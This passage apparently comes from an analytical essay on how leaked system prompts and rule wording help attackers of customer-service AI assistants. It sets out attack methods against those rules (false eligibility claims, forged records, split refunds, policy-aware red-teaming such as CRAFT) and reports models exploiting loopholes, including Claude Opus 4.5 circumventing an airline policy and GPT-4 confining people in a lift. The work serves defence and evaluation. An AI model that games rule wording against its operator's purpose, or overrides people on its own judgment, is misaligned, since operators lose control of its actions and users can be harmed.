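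Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied repeated refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Their 599 participants each rated 18 responses, and most saw either two or four refusals among them. Satisfaction with the refusals was low throughout. With two refusals, an explanation raised it from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, the rise was from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The explanations were only that the system had found too little or conflicting information, so they didn't show anyone how to make a better request.

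Both studies measured what people thought of a refusal, and neither tested whether an explanation helped them get what they needed. The evidence on that comes from AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. When a guardrail blocks an agent's action, the agent can read the reason and try something else. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents recovered from 9.1% of blocked actions when given explanations, compared with 5.5% without them, and blocked attempts fell from 983 to 719. Overall task success rose by only two percentage points, which could be chance.

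Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, found a larger benefit in a test of 70 attacks. After a blocked action, agents completed the user's task in 50% of cases when they received an explanation, compared with 32.5% when they received a generic denial. No attack succeeded with either message. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so no attacker could use what the explanations revealed.

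In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who read every message from the guardrail and could change both the user's messages and the agent's tool results in response. The team compared a fixed refusal with two kinds of explanation. One followed guidelines the team wrote by hand. The other also followed guidelines the system had learned by practising against an attacker who was learning too.

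| Message after a blocked action | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation, hand-written guidelines | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation, learned guidelines added | 31.1% | 68.4% |

When the guardrail had only the hand-written guidelines, explaining its refusals raised attack success by 9 percentage points but users' task completion by only 1.5. This happened even though the guidelines already prohibited it from revealing how it detected attacks or suggesting conditions that an attacker could meet just by claiming to.

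The last row of the table combines the effect of the new messages with that of better learned rules for what to block. A separate test with a stronger guardrail model isolated the effect of the messages. Replacing a fixed refusal with learned explanations, while keeping the learned blocking rules, raised the share of tasks completed from 60.1% to 86.1%, and attack success stayed at about 22%. So explanations don't have to help attackers. However, the learned guidelines come from a single training run, and Man and colleagues accept that attackers might find ways to exploit them in other settings.

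An explanation can be safe if it reveals no condition that an attacker could fake, as their example shows. A user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment based on the landlord's notice, which raises the rent by €100. An attacker has added a line to the notice redirecting the money to another account, and the guardrail blocks the payment. If the guardrail explains that a recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the attacker can forge a second record. It can instead explain that the user asked to change the amount and not the recipient, which lets the agent correct the payment.

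Refusals can also disclose protected information directly. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes 895 trials in which a model had a protected value in its context and an adversary tried to get it. The value appeared in 52 final answers, 27 of which were refusals that quoted it. The shop's assistant would make the same mistake if it said, "I can't confirm that Mrs Evans has moved to Elm Road."

The shop risks almost nothing by stating the £50 cap, since anyone can find it with ten questions. Stating the damaged-goods exception is riskier if the assistant takes the customer's word for the damage. If the shop requires the broken saucepan back before it pays, it can explain the exception to everyone, because a false claim no longer earns a refund.

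## Why does a written rule show where it can be avoided?

An operator writes a rule for a purpose but gives the assistant only the wording. The kitchenware shop's fourth rule bars links to other websites, presumably to keep the assistant from sending shoppers to rivals or fraudsters. A reply that names a rival and suggests looking it up would still send shoppers there, but it wouldn't break the rule because it contains no link.

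Let $H$ be the set of requests that the operator wants a rule to stop, and $T$ the set that the rule's wording catches. The rule gap is the part of $H$ that lies outside $T$:

$$H \setminus T = \{x : x \in H \text{ and } x \notin T\}$$

A request for the name of a cheaper shop falls in this gap, $H \setminus T$, and dishonest customers look for requests like it. The reverse set, $T \setminus H$, contains requests that the wording catches although the operator has no reason to refuse them, such as a request for a link to a manufacturer's recall notice. Honest customers suffer from these refusals.

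Attackers can usually guess $H$ without a leak. They can assume, for example, that a shop doesn't want to refund a saucepan that works. They don't know $T$, though, and from outside they can learn about it only one answer at a time. A leaked prompt gives them the rule's full wording, so they can compare it with the rule's likely purpose and look for requests that fall under one but not the other. They may find nothing useful, because some rules fit their purpose closely. But they can search without messaging the assistant, so the operator never sees the ideas that would have failed.

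The shop's short prompt is enough to illustrate five ways in which a gap can open.

### A trigger narrower than its purpose

The ban on links has this weakness because a link is only one way to send somebody to another website. A better version would be: "Do not direct customers to any other seller or website, whether by link, name or description. You may give the manufacturer's own safety and warranty pages." The second sentence is needed because the broader ban alone would also block more requests from honest customers.

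Anthropic found a gap of this kind while testing Claude Opus 4.5 on τ2-bench, a benchmark in which a model plays a customer service agent. An airline's policy in the test did not allow changes to flights booked in basic economy, its cheapest class. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's account of two ways the model got round this rule. It treated cancelling a flight and booking another as different from modifying a booking. It also noticed that basic economy passengers could change their cabin class and that other classes allowed flight changes, so a passenger could upgrade, change the flight and perhaps downgrade again.

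Each step complied with the policy's wording. The correct answer under the benchmark's scoring was a flat refusal, so the model lost marks. Nobody had asked it to look for loopholes, and Anthropic said it seemed to be acting out of empathy for customers in difficulty. A passenger with a copy of the policy could have worked out the same steps and asked for them.

Anthropic then clarified that the policy was intended to prevent any path to a modification, not just a direct one, and the model stopped using the loopholes. That is encouraging for operators because the fix was to state the purpose more clearly, without having to list every path in advance.

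The case also shows that people can disagree about $H$ itself. The airline may be happy if the passenger pays for the upgrade and keeps it, because it has sold a more expensive ticket. But if the passenger downgrades again, the airline has given away the flexibility that its cheapest fare was supposed to exclude. The airline has to decide which of these outcomes the rule is meant to stop before it can word the rule properly.

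### An exception that rests on an unchecked claim

If the assistant can't check whether goods are damaged, anyone who reports damage can use the shop's damaged-goods exception. A better version would be: "Refund the full price only if the order record shows that staff have confirmed the damage."

Zheng and colleagues describe the same weakness in rules about harmful content. If a model gives detailed answers once a user has established an "educational context", an attacker who learns this can write a jailbreak that meets that condition. They offer this as an illustration and did not test it. Such an exception is meant for teachers and students, but if the model accepts users' claims without checking them, anyone can use it by claiming to be one.

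A leak helps an attacker more when the exception is hard to guess. Damaged goods are an obvious reason for a refund, so a dishonest customer would probably try it without seeing the prompt. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the training company SecureFlag, describes a support chatbot whose prompt sends customers with the tier code "GOLD_42A" to a premium service. An attacker who extracts the prompt uses the details to pose as one of these customers. Hardly anyone would guess that code, but an attacker who has read it only has to repeat it, unless the application looks up each customer's tier itself.

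Knowing about an exception can be nearly useless if the claim it requires can be checked against a record. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a software vendor's demonstration, includes a simulated customer who claims to have booked a flight that morning, which would put the booking within the 24-hour cancellation window. The record shows that the booking is 13 days old. Another simulated customer lies about having insurance. Both know what to claim, but their claims fail if the assistant, or better still the booking software, checks them against the record.

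### A limit that applies separately each time

The shop caps the assistant's refunds at £50 per order. Suppose a customer buys four £50 pans and returns them all. The assistant can refund £50 if the pans were bought in one order, but £200 if they were bought in four. Over $n$ orders, the limit becomes £50 × $n$. The shop presumably wanted to cap the total the assistant could pay out without a member of staff, but the rule only limits the refund on each order.

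A better version would be "Do not refund more than £50 to one customer in any 30 days, counting all orders together." To follow this rule, the assistant needs a record of refunds made outside the current conversation. The shop also has to decide what to do about someone who opens a second account.

The bank in OWASP's guidance has a better limit, because its $5,000 a day applies to a user's combined transactions. The limit still renews daily, so a user could move $35,000 in a week. The same prompt also limits a user's total loans to $10,000, and that limit doesn't renew. An attacker who knows these numbers can tell how large each transaction can be and when to start again, but can go over the limit only if nothing reliable enforces it. OWASP therefore overstates the risk when it says that learning the numbers allows attackers to bypass the controls, for instance by making transactions above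 the limit.

### Two rules that conflict

As the case of the friend's broken present showed, the shop's prompt doesn't specify whether the refund rule or the ban on discussing other customers' orders takes priority. Someone who has read the prompt can choose a request that falls under both. For example, if they want to know what a friend paid for a present, they can complain that it is damaged, which gives the assistant a reason to discuss the price.

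In cases like this, $T$ isn't well defined because the wording both forbids and allows the request. The shop could add: "The rule on other customers' orders takes priority. If someone else placed the order, ask for that person to make the claim."

Lawyers have dealt with contradictory rules for much longer than AI developers have. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares the two fields. Law often ranks its rules. In the United States, for example, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Under one canon, or traditional principle for reading statutes, two truly contradictory provisions adopted at the same time both lose their effect. For the shop, this would cancel both the customer's refund and the friend's privacy, which is worse than applying either rule alone. He and colleagues found similar conflicts in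 principles that developers wrote for training models. For instance, an instruction to be as helpful to the user as possible often clashes with rules about safety.

### A list that seems complete

Suppose the shop decides that "do not discuss other customers" is too vague and replaces it with "Do not reveal other customers' names, addresses or phone numbers." The new rule is clearer, but it leaves out email addresses, delivery dates and what people bought. An attacker who reads the rule can see what is missing and ask for it. The assistant might also treat the list as complete and answer questions about anything not on it.

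A better version keeps the examples but makes clear that the rule covers more than those: "Do not reveal anything about other customers or their orders, including but not limited to names, addresses and phone numbers."

Attackers still can't assume that the model will allow whatever a leaked list leaves out, because it may have been trained to refuse those requests anyway.

### How many attempts does the text save?

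An attacker who knows where to look needs fewer attempts, which matters because operators can block users who keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose an attacker who hasn't seen the rules succeeds in 1 attempt out of 200, one who has seen them succeeds in 1 out of 5, and the operator blocks a user after 20 attempts. The chance of succeeding before the block is $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or about 9.5%, without the rules and $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or about 98.8%, with them. The success rates per attempt are invented, and estimating real ones takes experiments that compare the two kinds of attacker.

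| Attempts before the block | Blind attacker | Informed attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 67.2% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 98.8% |
| 200 | 63.3% | Almost 100% |

A limit on attempts is therefore a decent defence against guessing, but it does little to stop an attacker who has the text. Even if the shop blocked people after one failure, that attacker would do better than someone guessing with 20 attempts. The last row applies to anyone who can open ten accounts and make 20 attempts from each.

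The formula's result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If a leak exposes a usable gap in one shop out of five, and the first attempt always works where there is a gap, the informed attacker's first attempt still succeeds 1 time in 5 on average across many shops. But at any one shop, 20 attempts are no better than one, so the chance of success stays at 20% instead of rising to 98.8%. Blind attackers can also learn from each refusal, so their chances may improve as they go. Both effects narrow the difference between 9.5% and 98.8%, which is best taken as an illustration of how a modest advantage on each attempt can add up.

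### OWASP's example of three bans

OWASP describes a scenario in which a system prompt prohibits offensive content, external links and code execution. An attacker extracts the prompt, uses prompt injection to get past all three prohibitions, and can then run code on the operator's systems. OWASP gives no more detail, but readers can work out what an attacker would gain from reading each prohibition.

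The ban on code execution is the most informative. An operator has little reason to forbid an assistant to run code unless the assistant has a tool for it, so the ban gives an attacker a reason to look for one. There may be no tool, because the operator could have copied the ban from a template. In that case, persuading the assistant to ignore the ban achieves nothing, since a model that only writes text can't run a program. Removing the tool is therefore the surest defense. If the product needs the tool, the operator can run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to passwords, customer data or the rest of the network.

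An attacker might guess from the ban on external links that the chat window acts on web addresses in the model's replies. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the list's newest edition, mentions programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output. These programs can leak data without the user clicking on anything, because a web address can contain information, and fetching it sends that information to whoever runs the site. To prevent this, ordinary code can remove every address that isn't on an approved list before the reply reaches the screen, and the chat window can be set not to load outside resources.

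An attacker learns least from the ban on offensive content, because almost any company would want one. Its presence in the prompt suggests that the operator may be relying on the model to follow the rule, though there could also be a separate filter. A filter on the assistant's replies is the natural control, but it will sometimes be wrong because it has to judge meaning, unlike code that checks an address against a list.

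One input may target all three bans because they all depend on the model following the operator's text. If an injected instruction gets the model to ignore the system prompt, every rule in it fails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this happens 1 time in 10. All three bans then fail together that often, while three independent controls with the same failure rate would all fail together only 1 time in 1,000. The attacker may also want the bans to fail in combination, since running code could collect some data and an external link could send it out.

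This scenario is hypothetical, and the same injection might work for someone who had never seen the prompt. The leak helps an attacker choose a target, and OWASP has moved towards describing leaks this way. Its 2026 list replaced "System Prompt Leakage" with a wider entry, "Hidden Context Exposure", which also covers tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. Invicti explains that the entry treats exposure as something that makes other attacks worse rather than as a risk on its own. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, lists refusal mechanisms among the details that can make a prompt injection more targeted. Meiri works for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications, and cites no measurement of the size of this effect.

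### Wording or purpose?

Language models don't apply a rule word for word, as a computer program would, though the argument so far has assumed they do. An assistant with the original ban on links might well refuse to name a cheaper shop, because it can infer the ban's purpose. An attacker who relied on the gap in the wording would then have wasted an attempt.

Some evidence on how models read rules comes from a study by He and colleagues, who adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles and asked five open-weight models whether responses in real conversations complied with them. The models judged each response first without guidance, then with an instruction to read the rule narrowly, close to its text, and again with an instruction to read it broadly, in line with its purpose. Where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, all five models' unguided verdicts matched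 the broad reading more often. The unguided verdicts also had least in common with restrictive principles such as "omitted case", which holds that a rule doesn't cover what its text leaves out. If assistants behave similarly, they may protect email addresses even though the shop's rule lists only names, addresses and phone numbers.

That result should be read with care because many of the 56 rules are positive duties, such as supporting life, liberty and personal security. Reading a duty broadly can make it easier to satisfy, whereas reading a prohibition broadly makes it forbid more. He and colleagues single out two rules that most of the models read more narrowly, one about avoiding toxicity, racism, sexism and other harm, and one about not being harmful or offensive to non-Western traditions. Both contain prohibitions, so they are closer to refusal conditions than a duty to support liberty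 is. Two rules can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that models will interpret a ban broadly enough to serve its purpose.

The models also disagreed with one another a great deal. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two very general rules, one of them about desiring only humanity's benefit, the figure was above 85%. The team measured disagreement with entropy,

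$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\,\log P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of judges who reach verdict $y$. With logarithms to base 2, $D$ is 0 when all five agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one and about 0.97 when they split three to two. So an operator who avoids narrow wording by stating a very broad principle may find that $T$ depends on which model reads it. An attacker can't plan around such a rule precisely, but doesn't face a firm boundary either.

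Telling the judges how to read a rule usually reduced their disagreement, though some instructions worked for one rule and not for another. He and colleagues tested this on the five rules that had initially caused the most disagreement, so there was plenty of room for improvement. An operator could try the same thing by adding a line on how the assistant should treat cases that the rules don't mention.

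Reading rules broadly also causes problems. In one conversation that He and colleagues report, GPT-4 played the controller of a lift, governed by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model shut the doors and kept a couple inside for their safety. It acted on its interpretation of the law's purpose. In the shop example, an assistant that reads every rule broadly may close the rule gap but refuse many honest customers.

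### Understanding the purpose and ignoring it

A model can also understand what someone meant and still exploit the wording. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a supply of objects, such as gold rings, and told them to keep as many as possible while complying with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some". A model that handed over exactly one used a loophole, because people who ask for some rings normally expect more than one.

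Llama 3.1 70B gave the user one object in 318 of 480 trials (66%), and Gemini 2.0 Flash often did the same. The number of objects available, even 10,000, made no difference to either model's behavior. When the researchers asked whether the user wanted one object or more than one, both models answered correctly every time. Both could interpret the request correctly, but when given a conflicting goal, they acted on the reading that suited that goal. Other models, including most of the Qwen family, usually gave more than one object.

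A second experiment used sentences of the form "A and B or C", which have two possible meanings. The shop might write: "Give a full refund if the pan is faulty and under a year old or unopened." With $A$ for faulty, $B$ for under a year old and $C$ for unopened, the rule could mean either

$$(A \land B) \lor C \qquad \text{or} \qquad A \land (B \lor C)$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". A working pan that has sat unopened for two years qualifies under the formula on the left and not under the one on the right. Choi and colleagues put models in charge of a tax bill or a hand of cards, then swapped the payoffs to see whether the models changed their interpretation to match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 72B were among those more inclined to do so. The shop could remove the ambiguity by giving each condition its own line.

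The models in these tests are old, and they were explicitly told to pursue a competing goal. But the airline case involved a later model with no such instruction, and it also chose a reading that helped the customer. Commercial assistants generally have a competing goal built in, since operators want them to please people. An attacker who finds a gap in the shop's refund rule could therefore benefit from the assistant's helpfulness. Anthropic's fix suggests that a stated purpose can outweigh that helpfulness, at least when the customer isn't arguing back.

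### What training still refuses

Avoiding a rule in the system prompt doesn't remove the refusals that a developer has trained into the model. Let $R$ be the set of requests that the model would refuse because of its training. Assuming that it applies both its rules and its training reliably, an attacker can use only what remains:

$$H \setminus (T \cup R)$$

$R$ probably covers most of $H$ for a rule against helping with weapons and almost none of it for the shop's refund cap, so a gap in the wording matters much more for the cap. OWASP cautions that trained behaviour is no guarantee either, so a jailbreak may still work. But defeating training is a different task from finding a gap in a sentence, and the leaked sentence helps little with it.

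Exceptions complicate this because operators can switch off some trained defaults, so $R$ can depend on the prompt. Suppose a model is cautious by default about drug doses, and a hospital's system prompt allows full details for nurses. Someone who words a question to escape one of the hospital's prohibitions still faces the model's default caution, but someone who falsely claims to be a nurse may avoid it, since the prompt lifts that caution for nurses. An exception that lifts a trained default and rests on an unchecked claim is probably among the most useful parts of a leaked prompt for an attacker.

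## How much does knowing the rules raise attack success?

To find out what a leaked prompt is worth, researchers need to compare two attackers who differ only in whether they have read it. Both should attack the same assistant under the same rules, pursue the same goals and get the same number of attempts. The value of the text is then the difference between their attack success rates:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with the text}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without it}}$$

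Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) call for a test of this kind in *PolicySniff*. They studied a single hidden setting, whether an agent must ask for approval before it acts, and they accept that discovering the setting is not the same as benefiting from it. To show a benefit, someone would have to run the same injection procedure on the same deployments, with and without the information. None of the main experiments on attackers who know the rules fully does this, though one from IBM comes close.

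### Designing a clean test

*Fair ASR* (2026) proposes equalizing attempts by comparing jailbreaks at the same number of calls to the target model. Every attack from outside must make these calls, researchers can count them directly, and real attackers can make only a limited number.

The target has to stay the same as well. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defence identical tasks, because results mean little if one defence faced a stronger attack than another. It also pairs each attack with a control that keeps the legitimate instruction but omits the attack. For the kitchenware shop, the control could be a customer who simply asks for £80 back. If the assistant pays one time in ten, those refunds should not be attributed to either attacker's method.

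Feedback is harder to handle. An adaptive attacker changes the next attempt in the light of the system's last answer, and so can work out some of the rules without a leak. The text might be worth a lot to someone who can send one message and very little to someone who can send fifty. A full test would need four groups:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule text** | Guesses once | Learns from refusals |
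| **Rule text** | Plans once from the text | Plans from the text and adjusts |

If the attacker with only the text of the rules did better than the attacker with only feedback, operators would have more reason to worry about leaks than about customers who keep trying.

### A policy-aware attacker against an airline

A policy-aware attacker has the text of the rules and uses it to plan. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called CRAFT, built at IBM Research. Its main target was an agent that handles flight bookings under an airline's written policy. The tasks came from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a way around the rule on basic economy tickets. Of the 50 airline tasks, the team kept the 20 in which the customer wants something the policy forbids.

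An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, such as cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify. It did not count if the agent only handled the task badly in other ways.

CRAFT uses four language models. The first finds the parts of the policy relevant to the customer's request. The second uses them to choose a false premise under which the policy would allow the request, such as that the customer had bought insurance. The third lists true facts that the attacker should leave out. The fourth conducts the conversation, which can last up to 30 turns.

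The team ran each case four times, which makes 80 runs per attack. These are the results with GPT-4o as both attacker and airline agent:

| Attack | Success per run | Cases with at least one success in four runs |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional pressure | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Direct prompt injection | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Repeating the request | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Ordinary user | 42.5% | 60.0% |
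| Generic jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |

CRAFT beat the ordinary user by 27.5 points, but knowledge of the policy is only one of several differences between them. CRAFT also planned, lied and left out inconvenient facts, while the ordinary user just asked for something forbidden. The generic attacks aren't a clean comparison either, because all the attackers shared a template with an optional slot for the policy text, and some of the generic attacks may have had it too.

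GPT-4o against GPT-4o was also a favourable pairing for CRAFT. Across all 25 pairings of five attacking models with five defending ones, CRAFT's attack success rate averaged 61.1% and the ordinary user's 46.7%, a gap of 14.4 points. The gap was zero when GPT-4o-mini attacked a copy of itself, and 33.7 points when DeepSeek-V3 attacked Llama 3.3.

The last column of the table provides a check on the formula for repeated attempts, $P = 1 - (1-p)^n$. If attempts were independent, an ordinary user who succeeds 42.5% of the time would succeed at least once in four runs in $1 - 0.575^4$, or about 89%, of cases. The actual figure was 60%. For CRAFT, it was 85%, compared with 99% under the formula. Some cases were evidently much harder than others, so repeated attempts at the same rule helped the attacker less than the formula predicts.

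### Taking the policy analysis away

Nakash and colleagues also removed parts of CRAFT to see how much each contributed, again with GPT-4o on both sides. Without the model that picks out relevant passages, success fell from 70.0% to 55.0%. Without either of the planning models, which choose the false premise and the facts to omit, it fell to 50.0%. Together with the ordinary user's result, these figures nearly fill a two-by-two table:

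| | No policy analysis | Policy analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **No deception planning** | 42.5% (ordinary user) | 50.0% |
| **Deception planning** | 55.0% | 70.0% |

On this reading, policy analysis added 7.5 points for an attacker without a plan and 15 points for one with a plan. Planning added 12.5 points without the analysis and 20 points with it. This makes sense because knowing the conditions for a refund or cancellation is more useful to someone prepared to lie about meeting them. However, the top-left figure is not fully comparable, because the ordinary user's instructions also differed from those of the attackers in the other three groups.

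A more serious problem is that the attacker may still have had the policy when the policy analysis was removed. Nakash and colleagues describe the drop as the effect of removing either the analysing model or the policy knowledge itself, but they give a single figure, 55.0%, for both. If the attacker still had the full document, the 15-point drop measures the benefit of having the relevant passages highlighted. If it had no document, the drop is much closer to a measure of a leak's value.

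The sample is small too. Treating the 80 runs in each group as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{80} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{80}} \approx 0.15 \pm 0.148$$

or from almost nothing to about 30 points. This is only a rough guide. Runs of the same case tend to have similar results, which widens the interval, but both groups faced the same 20 cases, which narrows it. There is other evidence of noise in the results. Removing only the model that chooses the false premise cut success to 46.6%, which is lower than the 50.0% after removing both planning models.

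Over four runs per case, the full system succeeded at least once in 17 of the 20 cases, and the version without policy analysis did so in 15.

A larger test could settle the matter fairly cheaply. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent runs. For 55% against 70%, $n$ is about 160, twice what the airline test had. Detecting the smaller difference between 42.5% and 50% would take about 690 runs in each group.

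Even at face value, the rise from 55% to 70% is a factor of about 1.3, far below the 40-fold gain per attempt in the earlier invented example. The airline agent was so easy to mislead that the attacker succeeded more than half the time without policy analysis, which left little room for improvement. Airline rules are also fairly easy to guess, and GPT-4o's training data presumably included many of them. A leak could make a bigger proportional difference against an assistant that resists nearly all blind attempts, especially if its rules are unusual, but the airline test can't show that.

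### When the attacker knows the rule but can't satisfy it

The same attacker was far less successful in an online shop. For 30 retail cases, Nakash and colleagues added a rule that the agent must check a customer's secret token before doing anything sensitive, and gave it a tool to do so. In the test, the tool rejected every token, so the attacker could succeed only if the agent skipped the check or ignored the result.

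With GPT-4o on both sides, CRAFT succeeded in three of 120 runs (2.5%), and the ordinary user succeeded in none. An attacker who reads this rule learns that a token is required but still doesn't know the token. In the airline cases, by contrast, the attacker could learn from the policy which false claim to make, and the agent sometimes accepted it.

The other agents were less reliable. With GPT-4o as the attacker, CRAFT succeeded in 15.8% to 31.7% of runs, depending on the agent, compared with 0% to 18.3% for the ordinary user. The tool worked the same way for every agent, so the failures happened because these models didn't always use it or follow its answer.

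The airline and retail tests differ in too many ways for their success rates to show exactly how much the token mattered, but they do suggest that a leak's value to an attacker depends on which rule it reveals.

### Persistent attackers who know the rules

Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tested many more rules in *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*. They generated 300 company policies for 30 industries, such as a learning platform whose assistant must not edit students' essays. They kept 1,100 prohibitions that a judge could check from the conversation alone. An ordinary content filter classified nearly all of the forbidden requests as safe, so these were operators' own rules, the kind that training is least likely to cover.

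The team tried three ways of breaking them. The first was a single, open request for something forbidden. The second was a scripted conversation with two to four innocent messages before the forbidden one. In the third, an attacking model planned a conversation and adjusted it after every reply.

| Assistant | Adaptive attack | Scripted conversation | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
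| GPT-4o-mini | 37.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.4% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.4% | 1.7% | 1.8% |

In every run, the adaptive attacker had the full policy and was told which rule to break, so the rise from under 4% to between 25% and 84% cannot be attributed to knowing the rules. Another part of the study withheld the policy from the assistants instead. They then clearly broke the rules in 9.6% to 19.0% of replies to single requests, which shows how much the written policy had reduced violations.

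In the scripted conversations, sending a few innocent messages before the forbidden one made little or no difference for five of the six models, so conversation length alone was not enough to raise the success rate. The adaptive attacker had a plan and feedback, but it also had many more chances. It could try five strategies against each rule, with up to seven messages in each, and a single violation counted as a success. If the five strategies worked independently, GPT-4o's 25.1% would correspond to a success rate of about 5.6% per strategy, and Qwen3 8B's 84.4% to about 31%. Both are still well above the rates for single requests.

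An automated judge decided what counted as a violation. On a sample of 26 replies, it agreed only moderately with two human annotators, who thought some of the supposed violations didn't break the rule. The models were also already old when the study came out in November 2025, and several generations have followed them. The percentages are probably a poor guide to current assistants, although the difference between one request and a persistent attacker may well remain.

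### Persistent attackers who don't know the rules

More recent models still have trouble with persistent attackers, even ones who have never seen the policy. In *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6-Sol played a dishonest customer of an online shop. It had a goal, a cover story, a personality and a series of tactics to try as the assistant resisted, such as claiming another agent had already approved the request. It could not see the policy, the system prompt or the assistant's tools.

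For comparison, the same model played a customer with the same goal and facts but no prepared tactics. Both versions could read and respond to the assistant's replies.

| Assistant | No prepared tactics | Prepared tactics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.9% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22.2% | 36.0% |
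| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% |

On average, the story and tactics raised the failure rate from 20.5% to 39.3% without any access to the rules. That increase of about 19 points compares with 12.5 points for planning without policy analysis in the airline test.

These percentages can't be compared directly with CRAFT's, because they include more kinds of failure. An assistant failed if it took a forbidden action or didn't reach the correct final outcome. Suppose it refuses to send a gift card to a stranger's address, then refuses the proper refund the customer finally asks for. Hashemi Rad and colleagues count that as a failure by the assistant, while Nakash and colleagues would say the attack failed.

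The attacks also drew on slightly more knowledge than an outsider would have. The team wrote each attack first and then made sure the policy contained a rule against it. The simulated customer never saw that rule, but the people who wrote its tactics knew what the rule would forbid.

In a further test, the customer first made a legitimate, unrelated request, such as naming someone to collect an order, and attacked only after the assistant had helped. The average failure rate rose by another 17 points, to 56.3%. This effect was about as large as that of the policy analysis in the airline test, though the two were measured differently.

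Hashemi Rad and colleagues contrast their blind customer with CRAFT, whose planner reads the policy, but they did not test a version of their own customer that could read it. Adding one would come very close to the clean test, since the assistant, goals, tactics and message limit could all stay the same.

Neither this study nor the NVIDIA one isolates the effect of feedback. The blind customers all had it, and NVIDIA's adaptive attacker gained a plan, feedback and extra attempts at the same time. Still, attackers do well without the rules if they have a good story and can keep talking, so an operator who keeps the prompt secret still has to deal with them.

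### Knowing how a defence works

Attackers can also benefit from knowing how a guardrail works. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) studied AI systems that answer medical questions from a patient's record when an attacker has added a passage arguing for a wrong answer. Their defence separates the patient's findings, such as test results, from clinical judgments, such as diagnoses. If a judgment supports the system's answer, the defence checks the judgments against the findings, removes any judgments the findings don't support and has the system answer again.

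The team wrote three attacks with knowledge of this procedure, each aimed at a different step. One presents its recommendation as a finding so that the defence won't check it. They also tested an adaptive attacker that knew nothing of the defence but could see the system's answer and rewrite its passage up to five times. The table gives the range of results for a single model and a multi-agent system, in which several models discuss the case. It also includes eight fixed passages, adapted from earlier research and not tailored to the defence.

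| Attack | Knows the defence | Attempts | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three defence-aware passages | Yes | 1 | 19–52% | 3–14% |
| Adaptive attacker | No | Up to 6 | 54–84% | 27–35% |
| Eight fixed passages | No | 1 | 4–80% | 1–9% |

The first two rows do not establish that feedback helps attackers more than knowledge of the defence does. The adaptive attacker had up to six attempts and needed only one success. It also began with different passages, so it might have done better than the defence-aware attacks even without feedback.

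Simple arithmetic shows how much the extra attempts could matter. The best of the eight fixed passages got past the defence 9.1% of the time. Six independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.091)^6 \approx 0.44$$

The adaptive attacker that started from this passage succeeded 35% of the time against the single model and 31% against the multi-agent system, so extra attempts alone could explain its whole advantage. They may not, because six versions of one passage are unlikely to be independent, but the results don't distinguish the effect of feedback from that of repetition.

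Giving the defence-aware attacks six attempts could reverse the order. Assuming again that attempts are independent, they would succeed 17% of the time at a 3% success rate per attempt, and about 60% of the time at 14%. The adaptive attacker's results fall between those figures.

The first and third rows make a fairer comparison, because each passage got one attempt and no feedback. On average, the defence-aware passages succeeded about 8% of the time and the others about 4%. Knowing the defence may have doubled a small success rate, but most of the difference comes from one passage, which succeeded 13% to 14% of the time. Without the defence, that passage was also the most effective of the three, so it may simply have been more persuasive. The test sizes also differed, with 100 questions for the defence-aware passages and 591 for the others.

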